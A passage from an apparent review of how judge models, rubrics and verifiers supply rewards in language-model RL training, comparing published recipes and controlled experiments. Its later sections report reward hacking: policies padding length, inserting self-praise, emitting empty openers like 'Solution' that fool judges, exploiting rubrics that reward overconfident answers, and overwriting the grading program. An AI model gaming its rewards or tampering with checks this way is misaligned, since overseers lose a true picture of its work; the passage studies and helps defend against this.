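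A single chat score can also hide changes in opposite directions. In the preference run that Yang and colleagues compared with distillation, the Arena-Hard score for difficult prompts fell by a point between steps 100 and 160, while the creative writing score rose from 68.6 to 71.2. A developer who tracked only the difficult-prompt score would have stopped training earlier.

Benchmarks with known answers provide a partial check on the judges. During Qwen3's General RL stage, the score on LiveBench, which covers several kinds of question and doesn't use a judge, rose by 4 points. Some of its questions test instruction-following, so the rule-based rewards may have contributed to the gain. These benchmarks can't measure whether an essay has improved, and the stage-by-stage tables include no human ratings.

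The developers also introduced new prompts and new graders at the same time. A policy trained on general requests for hundreds of steps might get better at answering them under almost any sensible reward. DeepSeek also lowered the sampling temperature for R1's second round, the Qwen team added more than 20 kinds of task at once, and NVIDIA imposed its length cap. To attribute the gain to a judge, a developer would have to repeat the stage with the same prompts and settings and change only the reward.

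### What the developers disclosed

The table compares what each developer published about the stage in which a model supplied preference or chat rewards:

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 | Olmo 3 Think | Nemotron-Cascade | Nemotron-Cascade 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing proportions | Total prompts of each kind, but not the mix in the last 400 steps | Omitted | Prompts of each kind | Single-purpose stage; sizes of data sources given | Single-purpose stage; data sources named without their shares |
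| Length of stage | 400 steps | Omitted | 750 steps, later 2,300 | About 800 steps | About 30 steps |
| Reward scale | Formula given, but not the range of the reward models' scores | Omitted | 0 to 1 | No fixed range; language penalty given | Left to an earlier NVIDIA report |
| Judge prompt | Labelling instructions published | Omitted | Published | None needed for its reward model | Omitted |
| Judge identity | V3 as labeller; reward models share R1's design | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct with references; reward model's base omitted | Qwen3 32B | Reward model built on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | A 235B Qwen3 model with further training |
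| Scores by stage | Yes | For the 32B model | Yes | Yes | Only for parts of the process |

The missing proportions affect how we read R1's published scores, but we can't infer them from those scores. If general requests filled most of each batch in the last 400 steps, the large rise in chat scores is unsurprising, and it is more notable that maths scores held up with so little maths training. If the batches were mostly maths and code, the reward models changed R1's style with very few examples, which would make their influence much stronger than their short use suggests.

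Outsiders also can't tell how much each of the three kinds of reward in General RL contributed to Qwen3's 4.4-point rise on Arena-Hard, because its column has gaps.

Because Olmo 3's checkpoints are public, outsiders could ask people to compare responses from the DPO checkpoint and the checkpoint after 2,300 RL steps in a blind test. If people preferred the DPO checkpoint as clearly as AlpacaEval's judge did, the 9.5-point fall would reflect a real loss of quality. Otherwise, the fall would more likely reflect a quirk in the benchmark.

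## Experiments that change only the reward

Li, Zhao and colleagues warn in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) that recipes that use the same RL method can still differ in their prompts, their verifiers and the models that wrote their examples. A controlled experiment avoids these differences by changing only the grader. The few published examples suggest that replacing a program with a model judge helps a little when the answers are plain numbers and a lot when the program can't parse them.

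### Tests inside the recipes

*Tülu 3* (Lambert et al.) reports such a test, in which adding a reward model's scores to the verifier's reward gave noisier results than using the verifier alone. Every prompt in that stage had an answer or a requirement that a program could check, so the reward model had little to add. The result is a reason not to mix in a reward model's scores when a program can correctly check a maths answer, but it isn't evidence about open-ended requests.

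DeepSeek tested R1's language reward on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that it had fine-tuned on R1's responses. The reward kept language use steady during RL, while the model trained without it mixed languages more as training went on. Maths scores were about the same in both runs, and coding scores were slightly lower with the reward. This is good evidence that a simple program can enforce a preference about style with little loss in performance, at least in a 7B model. The loss could be different in R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

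*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on a model from the Chinese company StepFun, compares two graders for science and maths questions over 450 RL steps. Using model judges instead of Hugging Face's Math-Verify program raised scores by an average of 2.0%. StepFun ran the comparison on an internal model and kept using programs to grade logic, code and checkable instructions.

Gains of this size need careful interpretation, because the method used to extract answers can also change a score. *Tülu 3* reports that extracting the final answer in three ways instead of one sometimes raised MATH scores by up to 10 points, with no change to the model. A reward that only teaches a model to put its answer where the program can extract it can therefore raise the score without improving the model's maths.

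### Swapping the program for a judge

In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Meta's researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base six times, using two sets of problems and three graders. One set was DeepScaleR, where many answers are plain numbers. The other was their own Principia Collection, about 249,000 graduate-level problems whose answers are equations, matrices, sets and similar objects. The table gives the average score on eight benchmarks, where the untrained model scored 13.3:

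| Training problems | Math-Verify (program) | general-verifier (small judge) | GPT-OSS-120B (large judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 28.7 | 29.9 | 30.5 |
| Principia Collection | 16.3 | 9.5 | 31.8 |

On DeepScaleR, the large judge beat the program by 1.8 points, close to StepFun's figure and to the roughly two points that Huang and colleagues gained by adding general-verifier to a program. On the Principia problems, the gap was 15.5 points.

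Training with the small judge, general-verifier, lowered the policy's AIME 2024 score from 12.5 to 0.4, probably because the judge accepted too many wrong answers. On the researchers' test of 168 difficult comparisons, general-verifier and GPT-OSS-120B each accepted just over 90% of the correct answers, but 17% of the answers that general-verifier accepted were wrong, compared with 3% for GPT-OSS-120B.

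GPT-OSS-120B also had an advantage as the grader because it had written the Principia problems and their reference answers. It attempted each problem eight times, compared the answers for equivalence, and kept one only if at least five agreed. It then graded responses against its own answers, using its own standard of equivalence. Another judge of equal quality might have done less well. Still, the policy trained with its grades rose from 12.5 to 22.7 on AIME 2024, whose problems GPT-OSS-120B didn't write, so the policy did more than learn to match its grader.

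### A judge trained on the policy's own responses

A second set of experiments in the same paper compares judges with both reward models and programs. The researchers first used RL to train Qwen3-32B as a judge. To create the training data, Qwen3-1.7B, which would later be trained as the policy, wrote 16 responses to each of a set of hard-to-check problems, and GPT-OSS-120B labelled each response correct or incorrect. Qwen3-32B received a reward of 1 whenever its verdict matched the label. The training set had 18,774 examples.

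The researchers then trained Qwen3-1.7B on 3,000 maths problems at a time, with different graders. They called a problem easy to check if Math-Verify could confirm its answer and hard to check if it couldn't. The scores are averages over five maths competitions, and the policy started at 35.2:

| Training problems | Reward model | Math-Verify | Trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check, no reference | 37.3 | – | 41.2 |
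| Easy to check, with reference | – | 39.6 | 40.9 |
| Hard to check, no reference | 36.0 | – | 43.4 |
| Hard to check, with reference | – | 35.7 | 43.2 |

The program did reasonably well on problems it could parse and added almost nothing on the rest. The judge did best on the hard-to-check problems. A developer with a good judge can therefore gain from problems that a recipe like R1's would leave out.

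The comparison with the reward model is harder to interpret, because the judge had 32 billion parameters and the reward model had 8 billion. At equal size, the judge had no advantage. The policy scored 35.7 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct prompted as a judge and 36.0 with a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B. Yet Qwen3-1.7B reached 38.8 when it judged its own responses. The underlying model's ability seems to matter at least as much as whether it writes out its reasoning.

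Training the judge helped only when it was trained on the policy's own responses. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, the policy scored 41.9 without this training and 43.4 with it. The policy scored 41.1 when the judge was trained on responses from a Llama model, and 40.4 when it was trained on responses from Qwen3-8B. All three trained judges had become more accurate on held-out responses from the model whose responses they were trained on. The differences in policy score are small and may be partly due to chance, but they fit the results of the grader accuracy tests, where a high score on fixed examples did not reliably predict what happened in RL.

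These experiments also compare the same judge with and without reference answers, which DeepSeek's and Moonshot's reports do not. References made the untrained Qwen3-32B judge 16% more accurate but did not clearly improve the policy. It scored 41.2 with references and 41.9 without them on the maths competitions, and 18.3 with them and 16.5 without them on a physics test. The policy was small and the runs lasted at most 1,000 steps, so these results don't settle DeepSeek's concern about reward hacking.

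#### The open-ended test used a different judge

Meta's researchers present their method as one recipe for easy-to-check, hard-to-check and open-ended tasks. For open-ended requests, Qwen3-1.7B, which had no training as a judge, compared pairs of its own responses to 1,000 WildChat prompts. The researchers didn't use the judge they had trained on maths, so the experiment doesn't test whether practice in grading maths makes a model better at grading writing. The same question remains open for Kimi K2's critic.

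| Grader | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard 2.0, hard prompts | Arena-Hard 2.0, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 37.5 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Skywork reward model | 43.0 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| Athene reward model | 38.0 | 4.3 | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, one response at a time | 40.1 | 5.3 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, pairs | 43.9 | 8.5 | 14.7 |

Training with the paired judge gave the best results on two of the three tests, though its lead on AlpacaEval was under a point and one reward model beat it on creative writing. When the judge scored responses one at a time instead, the trained model did worse on hard prompts than the starting model. OpenAI models picked the winners in all three tests, so the gains reflect those models' preferences.

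### A rubric instead of a single score

In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared rewards on a much larger policy, an Alibaba in-house model with 235 billion parameters. They kept the starting model and RL data the same and replaced only the reward model with a judge that works from a rubric.

The judge, a Qwen3 model of the same size, starts from general written guidance on what to value. It compares each response with another drawn at random from the same group. It lists the important differences, turns them into weighted criteria, and scores each criterion from −2 to 2. A program then computes the weighted average. Suppose a response is somewhat more persuasive than the other, for +1 with a weight of 3, but much worse organized, for −2 with a weight of 1. Its score is

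(3 × 1 + 1 × (−2)) / 4 = 0.25

so it wins narrowly. The full system can also add or subtract points for requirements that a program checks.

| Benchmark | Reward model | Rubric, one response at a time | Rubric, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 82.3 | 82.7 | 83.0 |
| IFScale (many instructions at once) | 54.8 | 56.2 | 59.0 |
| EQ-Bench (emotional understanding) | 82.2 | 81.6 | 81.2 |
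| JudgeMark-v2 (judging writing) | 43.8 | 49.4 | 54.4 |
| Chinese SimpleQA (short facts) | 78.9 | 77.2 | 79.1 |
| Average | 68.4 | 69.4 | 71.3 |

Most of the 2.9-point gain comes from JudgeMark-v2, which measures how well a model judges writing rather than how well it writes. Without that test, the paired rubric's lead over the reward model shrinks to 1.0 point. The 4.2-point gain on IFScale is more useful evidence that the answers improved, but some of it could come from the program checks instead of the judge. The EQ-Bench score fell by a point.

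As in Meta's open-ended test, comparing pairs of responses worked better on average than scoring them one at a time. It also took a lot of compute. The judge ran on 128 GPUs, and scoring took 45% of the time in each training step, more than generating the responses did. The 149-step run lasted about five days.

### Two recipes without a matched control

*Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions from about 100,000 US government scientific documents. GPT-OSS-120B wrote each question and a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria for it. During RL the policy saw only the question, while the judge, GPT-OSS-20B, also saw the rubric and the source passage.

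| Test | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric score on held-out questions | 26.1% | 71.7% |
| GSM8K | 84.5% | 85.4% |
| MATH | 50.1% | 52.9% |
| GPQA Main (science) | 25.2% | 33.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 24.2% | 32.3% |

The rubric score rose the most, but the same judge supplied both the reward and the score. The science tests don't depend on that judge. But their questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and the starting model did no better. Lambert and colleagues measured 29.5% for the same Llama model on GPQA with each of two prompts. With that score as the baseline, the gain on the main set would be about 4 points instead of 9. GPQA Diamond is a subset of the main set, so its gain isn't separate confirmation.

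This experiment has no second RL run with a different reward. Bhattarai and colleagues argue that several criteria are better than one overall score because random errors partly cancel out. If a judge's errors on *M* equally weighted criteria are independent and each has variance τ², the error in the total score has variance τ²/*M*. But a judge that misreads a response may mark it wrongly on every criterion, and then the errors cancel out very little. A run on the same questions with one overall score would have tested the argument. The researchers also trained an SFT model on the documents. That model scored 41.8% on the rubric test, but they didn't test it on the four outside benchmarks. They acknowledge that they have results from only one run and haven't ruled out reward hacking.

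#### Apriel-Reasoner uses only programs

Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026), in *Apriel-Reasoner*, describe a ServiceNow model with 15 billion parameters and no judge in its RL. Its starting model had been through SFT but no RL or preference training, and all the RL data is public:

| Task | Share of training | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 40% | Exact match with the final answer |
| Code | 25% | Pass or fail on test cases |
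| Logic puzzles | 15% | A program for each kind of puzzle |
| Checkable instructions | 10% | Share of requirements met |
| Function calling | 10% | Correct function name and valid inputs |

The team added a penalty for responses that come close to the length limit. For correct responses, they multiplied the penalty by the share of correct responses in the group, which makes it smaller on hard problems. If a long response would normally lose 0.5 and a quarter of the group is correct, a correct response loses 0.125 and a wrong one loses 0.5.

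After 250 steps, about 36 hours on 64 GPUs, the model had improved on AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench and two tests of science and general knowledge, and its reasoning was 30–50% shorter. *Apriel-1.5-OpenReasoner*, which describes the model under another name, reports that it matches strong open-weight models of similar size while using fewer tokens. Verifiers alone can therefore substantially improve a mid-sized model on tasks that programs can score. These benchmarks don't measure whether the model's writing also got better or worse. Tülu 3's verifier-only stage had a small side effect outside the tasks it rewarded, lowering the 8B model's average on safety tests from 87.2 to 85.5.

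Apriel-Reasoner has no matched run with a judge, but it reports a problem that could affect one. Tasks that finish quickly can crowd out slower ones. In the first logged batch, function calling made up 20.5% of the responses instead of the intended 10%, and logic made up only 5.7% instead of 15%. The team corrected this by sampling under-represented tasks more often. Replacing a fast checking program with a slow judge could shift the shares in the same way, so an experiment meant to change only the reward could also change the mix of tasks.

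### Where the results conflict

Experiments that combine judges with verifiers have had mixed results. Tülu 3 did worse with both, whereas Olmo 3's mixed run kept its chat scores high at 7B. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a model for Indian languages, describes several failed attempts to reintroduce verifiable rewards after RL against a trained judge. One of them sent 70% of prompts to the judge and 30% to a verifier. Each prompt in that mix had a single grader, whereas Tülu 3 added two scores for the same response, so adding scores can't be the only cause of trouble. Olmo 3 Think sent about 20% of prompts to the judge. The models and judges differ too much for these results to establish a best ratio.

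They also disagree about how good a grader has to be. Meta's researchers concluded from general-verifier's failure that even a slightly imperfect grader can badly damage training, while *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training is robust to wrong rewards. The tasks may explain some of the difference, because that paper studies rubrics in which a judge answers yes or no to each criterion and the reward is a weighted sum. With ten equally weighted criteria, one wrong verdict changes the reward by 0.1, whereas a wrong verdict on whether two equations are equal changes it by 1. The kind of mistake also matters, since general-verifier worked well on DeepScaleR's simpler answers.

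### From small policies to large recipes

Judges should keep their advantage on complicated answers with large models, because that advantage depends mainly on whether a program can read the answer. It might even grow, since Huang and colleagues found that programs rejected correct answers more often when they came from stronger models. Comparing pairs helped both a 1.7B policy and a 235B one, which is some evidence that the benefit doesn't depend on size.

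The size of Meta's gains is less likely to carry over. The policy gained 8.2 points with the best judge, which was about 19 times larger. When Qwen3-1.7B judged itself, it gained 3.6 points, or 2.6 if it was first trained as a judge. Meta reports similar conclusions with 8B policies, but those were still much smaller than the judge. A developer training one of the strongest models available has no such judge, and Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4's specialists grade their own work.

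Most of these experiments were also short. DeepSeek-V3.2's mixed stage ran for thousands of steps, compared with 149 for Open Rubric System and 450 for StepFun's test. The judge that failed in Huang and colleagues' experiments seemed to work until about step 450, so a comparison that stopped there could have missed the collapse.

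## How models exploited judge rewards, and the limits developers set

DeepSeek kept the preference stage of R1's training short because longer training against a reward model had led to reward hacking. MiniMax and Moonshot used judges for longer and reported weaknesses in their own graders. Researchers have since planted flaws in judges to measure how quickly a policy finds them, and have attacked rubrics and judges directly.

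### DeepSeek-R1's graph

A graph in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* shows reward rising and performance on Codeforces programming problems falling during a training run with the helpfulness reward model. DeepSeek's explanation is that a policy can learn responses that suit a reward model's biases but that people wouldn't prefer, and that this can make the policy worse at complex reasoning.

The graph shows that reward can rise while a skill declines. It is weaker evidence that the policy was exploiting the reward model, because Codeforces doesn't measure helpfulness. The answers might really have become more helpful while programming declined from lack of practice. DeepSeek could have tested this by asking people to compare responses from early and late in the run. It doesn't identify the bias, show an example response, or report either a repeat run or a run of the same length without the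 reward model.

DeepSeek cites this result as its reason for limiting preference rewards to R1's last 400 steps. The graph supports having some limit, but not 400 steps in particular. We also can't tell how close R1 itself came to the same problem. Its Codeforces rating rose over the second RL round as a whole, but it could have peaked before DeepSeek added the reward models and fallen afterwards.

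### Long answers and confident answers

MiniMax found that its judges scored long responses higher than concise ones that might have been better, regardless of reasoning quality. According to *MiniMax-M1*, the company first tried to fix this before RL by varying the length, source and quality of the judge's training examples, adding examples designed to expose weaknesses, and changing the judge's architecture. These measures often failed once RL began. A likely reason is that the policy can produce responses unlike any the judge was trained on.

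MiniMax therefore also monitored response length during RL. When responses grew longer and earned higher judge rewards without any gain in task success or depth of reasoning, it immediately recalibrated the judge. It also clipped and normalized rewards to reduce the effect of extreme scores. The report is good evidence that the problem occurred. However, it gives no thresholds, number of recalibrations or before-and-after results, so it is weak evidence that the solution worked. The monitoring is also harder to apply to poems than to science questions, where developers can use known answers to check whether longer responses are more often right.

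For Kimi K2, Moonshot set a maximum response length for each type of task, and truncated and penalized responses that exceeded it. A program can enforce this limit regardless of how the judge scores a response, but the policy can still pad its responses up to the maximum.

An appendix to *Kimi K2* includes the general rubrics the model uses to judge its own responses. They favour responses that are clear, conversational and focused on the request. Two further rules, meant to prevent reward hacking, ban opening compliments such as "Good question!" and ban sentences explaining why the response is good, which could raise the score without improving the answer.

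Moonshot acknowledges that its rubrics may sometimes lead K2 to overstate its certainty where caution would be better. The rubrics favour a single clear answer when the user wants a recommendation. Moonshot also says its rules prohibit disclaimers such as "I might be wrong", although neither of the two printed rules mentions them. The warning is based on the rubrics' wording, and Moonshot doesn't report how often K2 overstates its certainty.

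### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, developers don't know all of a judge's biases or when the policy starts to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding a bias themselves:

training reward = clean score + 0.5 × b

An ordinary judge with a rubric gives the clean score. A second judge sets b to 1 if the response contains a chosen feature, such as self-praise, and to 0 otherwise. A self-praising response with a clean score of 0.4 therefore earns 0.9, more than a better response that earns 0.7.

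The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following and health questions, using Qwen3.5-27B for both judges. They tested four features on each task, and the policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. They dated the start of hacking to the step when two measures had passed set thresholds: the gap between the training reward and the clean score, and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature.

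| Task | Rewarded feature | Hacking began at step | Early odds ratio | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | None | – | – | 33.3 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | A set format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| Health | None | – | – | 47.4 |
| Health | Blessing phrases | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
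| Health | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |

The benchmarks are IFBench for instructions and HealthBench for health. The odds ratio is calculated from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. It is the odds of finding the feature in a good response divided by the odds of finding it in a poor one. If a feature appears in a fifth of good responses (odds of 1 to 4) and a third of poor ones (odds of 1 to 2), the ratio is 0.5.

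Hacking tended to begin sooner when the feature already accompanied good answers, probably because training reinforced both together. Six runs are too few to establish this firmly, but Egashira and colleagues also found that grading errors spread more easily when they accompanied correct answers. Self-praise took longest to appear but lowered the benchmark scores most.

The set format spread more slowly than the other features once the policy had found it. A policy can exploit a judge's bias only if it can write what the judge rewards, and the untrained model was less reliable at writing this format. When Wang and colleagues asked it to produce each feature, it managed the set format 66% of the time and each of the others at least 95% of the time.

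Benchmarks scored by model judges didn't always reveal the damage. The model trained to praise itself on instruction tasks scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 8.5 for the model trained without the bias, but it scored 9.6 points lower on IFBench. The Arena-Hard judge may also have rewarded the self-praise, although the self-praising health model scored lower than its counterpart.

The six-out-of-eight result doesn't estimate how often ordinary judges get exploited, because the researchers chose a large, consistent bonus, while real biases are mixed together and may be weaker. The clean score also comes from a language model, so it has biases of its own.

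#### Finding the start of hacking in training logs

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for reward hacking. It receives the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate clean score or the planted bias. It compares early and late responses, proposes a shortcut that the policy may have learned, measures how common the shortcut is, and narrows down when it began to spread.

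Across the six hacked runs, the best version of the agent was off from the reference starting points by a total of 120 steps. The format run accounted for 82 of those steps, and its reference starting point was also the least certain, ranging from 301 to 443 depending on the thresholds. The average error on the other five runs was less than 8 steps. A simpler monitor that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs. Because the agent needs later responses for comparison, it may be most useful for finding a checkpoint to return to.

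### A rubric that rewards an unsupported answer

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a bad answer. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) had language models write rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence can't answer. One question requires a single percentage, without hedging, for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The evidence includes no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain results for hospital patients. An honest answer has to explain that the evidence doesn't support any percentage.

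A Claude Sonnet model wrote a 100-point rubric for this question. It gave 15 points for stating one percentage, 15 for avoiding uncertain language and 20 for giving 0.0% for prevention, on the grounds that there were no trials. But a lack of trials doesn't show that a drug has no effect. Claude Opus, told to maximize the score, answered 0.0%. Claude Haiku, grading with the rubric, gave this answer 100 points and the honest one 36.

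The error was in the rubric, so a more accurate judge wouldn't have fixed it. It is an extreme version of the risk Moonshot describes for K2, whose rubrics favour decisive answers even when a question doesn't have one.

Qin and colleagues repeated the test on 150 questions with rubrics written by eleven models. They counted a rubric as exploited if an answer that went beyond the evidence scored at least as high as an honest one. The share of rubrics exploited ranged from 8% for Claude Opus 5 to 26% for GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 harder questions, the rates ranged from 36% to 98%. Rubrics based on a prepared list of what the evidence did and didn't support were never exploited on those 45, though this is partly because the model checking the answers used the same lists.

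Telling the rubric writer to reward faithful use of evidence reduced exploits but did not eliminate them. On the harder questions, the exploit rate fell from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5 and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. These rates also depend on which model checks the answers. Given the same 45 answers and scores, one model found 15 exploits, another 30 and a third 34. The percentages are therefore less reliable than the finding that generated rubrics can reward unsupported claims.

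The researchers didn't train a policy on these rubrics. Their attacker read each rubric before answering, which a policy in RL usually can't do. But a policy gets many attempts and can learn that confident answers score higher.

### Judges that accept an empty answer

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a simpler exploit when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy had stopped solving problems and was writing only opening phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, marked these responses correct even though it had a reference answer.

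They then tested ten such responses, including a colon and a blank space, on five sets of questions. Every judge had a reference answer:

| Judge | Average share accepted | Highest share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| general-verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
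| Retrained Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct also judged Qwen3's answers against references, but outsiders can't test whether the same trick would have worked there because they don't have the judge's instructions.

The newer and stronger judges in this test accepted fewer empty answers on average, but Claude 4 Sonnet still accepted a blank space as the answer to 57.7% of one set of maths problems. Gupta and Joshi describe a later study with the same weakness, in which 5 of 10 maths runs against a judge collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty responses. The newest judges that Zhao and colleagues tested were o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, so their rates may not apply to the strongest judges of late 2026.

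Asking the judge to reason first wasn't a reliable defence. Combined with a vote over five verdicts, it lowered the average acceptance rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised it for the smaller Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%. Removing the question from the prompt worked better on maths. On grade-school problems, it cut the larger model's acceptance of empty responses from 87.6% to zero, possibly because a judge that can see the question solves it and then compares its own solution, rather than the policy's, with the reference. On a set of general reasoning questions, the same change only lowered the rate from 62.3% to 50.1%, and the judge needs some of those questions to understand the answer.

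Zhao and colleagues retrained the judge by adding 20,000 responses, each cut off after its first sentence and labelled wrong, to 160,000 ordinary examples. The retrained judge almost stopped accepting empty answers and agreed with human graders about as well as GPT-4o did. The extra examples targeted this weakness, so the result doesn't show that the judge would resist other exploits.

### Programs can be exploited too

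MiniMax removed true/false maths questions and rewrote multiple-choice ones to require a written answer, so that grading programs would not reward guesses. Moonshot had already removed true/false questions for Kimi k1.5.

Weak tests are harder to remove. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, an attacker looked for wrong repairs that would pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. It succeeded on 18.4% of sampled tasks with one attempt and 28.5% with repeated attempts. When a language model wrote new tests intended to be better, 61.9% of them were defective and rejected the known correct repair.

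Policies also find such gaps during training. In a logic task, models had to infer a general rule from examples, but the grading program checked only whether they labelled the examples correctly. Some models learned to list the labels without finding a rule. From about step 250, the reward kept rising while performance on the real task stalled. In another study, the policy could overwrite the program that graded its work. One model eventually did this in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the tasks.

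Some gaps cause less harm. In one programming experiment, weak unit tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on separate tests by only 0.20. Errors in a checking program are also usually easier to fix than errors in a judge model. A developer can read the code, reproduce the error and add a test, but retraining a judge to fix one error may change its other verdicts.

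### How the safeguards compare

| Safeguard | Example | How it limits exploitation | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer judged steps | DeepSeek-R1 | Gives an exploit less time to spread | The policy finds an exploit early |
| Length-balanced training pairs | DeepSeek-R1 | Makes length less useful for predicting which response wins | The reward model learns another bias |
| Scoring only the final answer | DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness reward | Keeps long reasoning from influencing the grader | The exploit is in the answer itself |
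| Reference answers | Kimi k1.5 | Gives the judge something to compare with | The judge accepts a response without really comparing it |
| Updating the judge | MiniMax-M1, Kimi K2 | Can correct a bias during training | Nobody notices the bias |
| Verifiable tasks in the mix | MiniMax-M1 | Lowers the reward if maths or code gets worse | The policy exploits the judge on other prompts |

DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot don't report matched runs with and without these safeguards, so most of the evidence comes from other experiments.

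A 400-step limit would have prevented hacking in only two of the six runs that Wang and colleagues recorded, because hacking in the other four began before that point. Step counts don't transfer directly between models, but a shorter stage still limits how far an exploit can spread. It also gives the policy less time to learn from the judge's accurate scores.

*RRM* (2024) provides some support for using length-balanced pairs. Policies wrote shorter answers when their reward model was trained on preferred and rejected responses that were closer in length. The new training data differed in other ways too, so length balance may not explain the whole effect. MiniMax's experience suggests that better training data can reduce length bias without preventing it from returning during RL.

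Of the limits developers set, scoring only the final answer has the least direct evidence. Zhao and colleagues' judges accepted a single colon as a correct answer, even when given a reference answer, so a judge can make this mistake without seeing long reasoning.

Updating a judge can work well against a known weakness, as the retraining on cut-off responses shows, but someone has to find the weakness first. K2's updates use tasks with known correct answers, so they may do little to correct a rubric that favours confidence on questions without such answers.

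Continuing to train on maths and code directly addresses the decline in Codeforces score shown in DeepSeek's graph, but it could also remove a sign that the policy is exploiting the judge. A policy could learn to exploit the judge when writing essays while its Codeforces score stayed high, so developers would still need people to compare essays from early and late in training.
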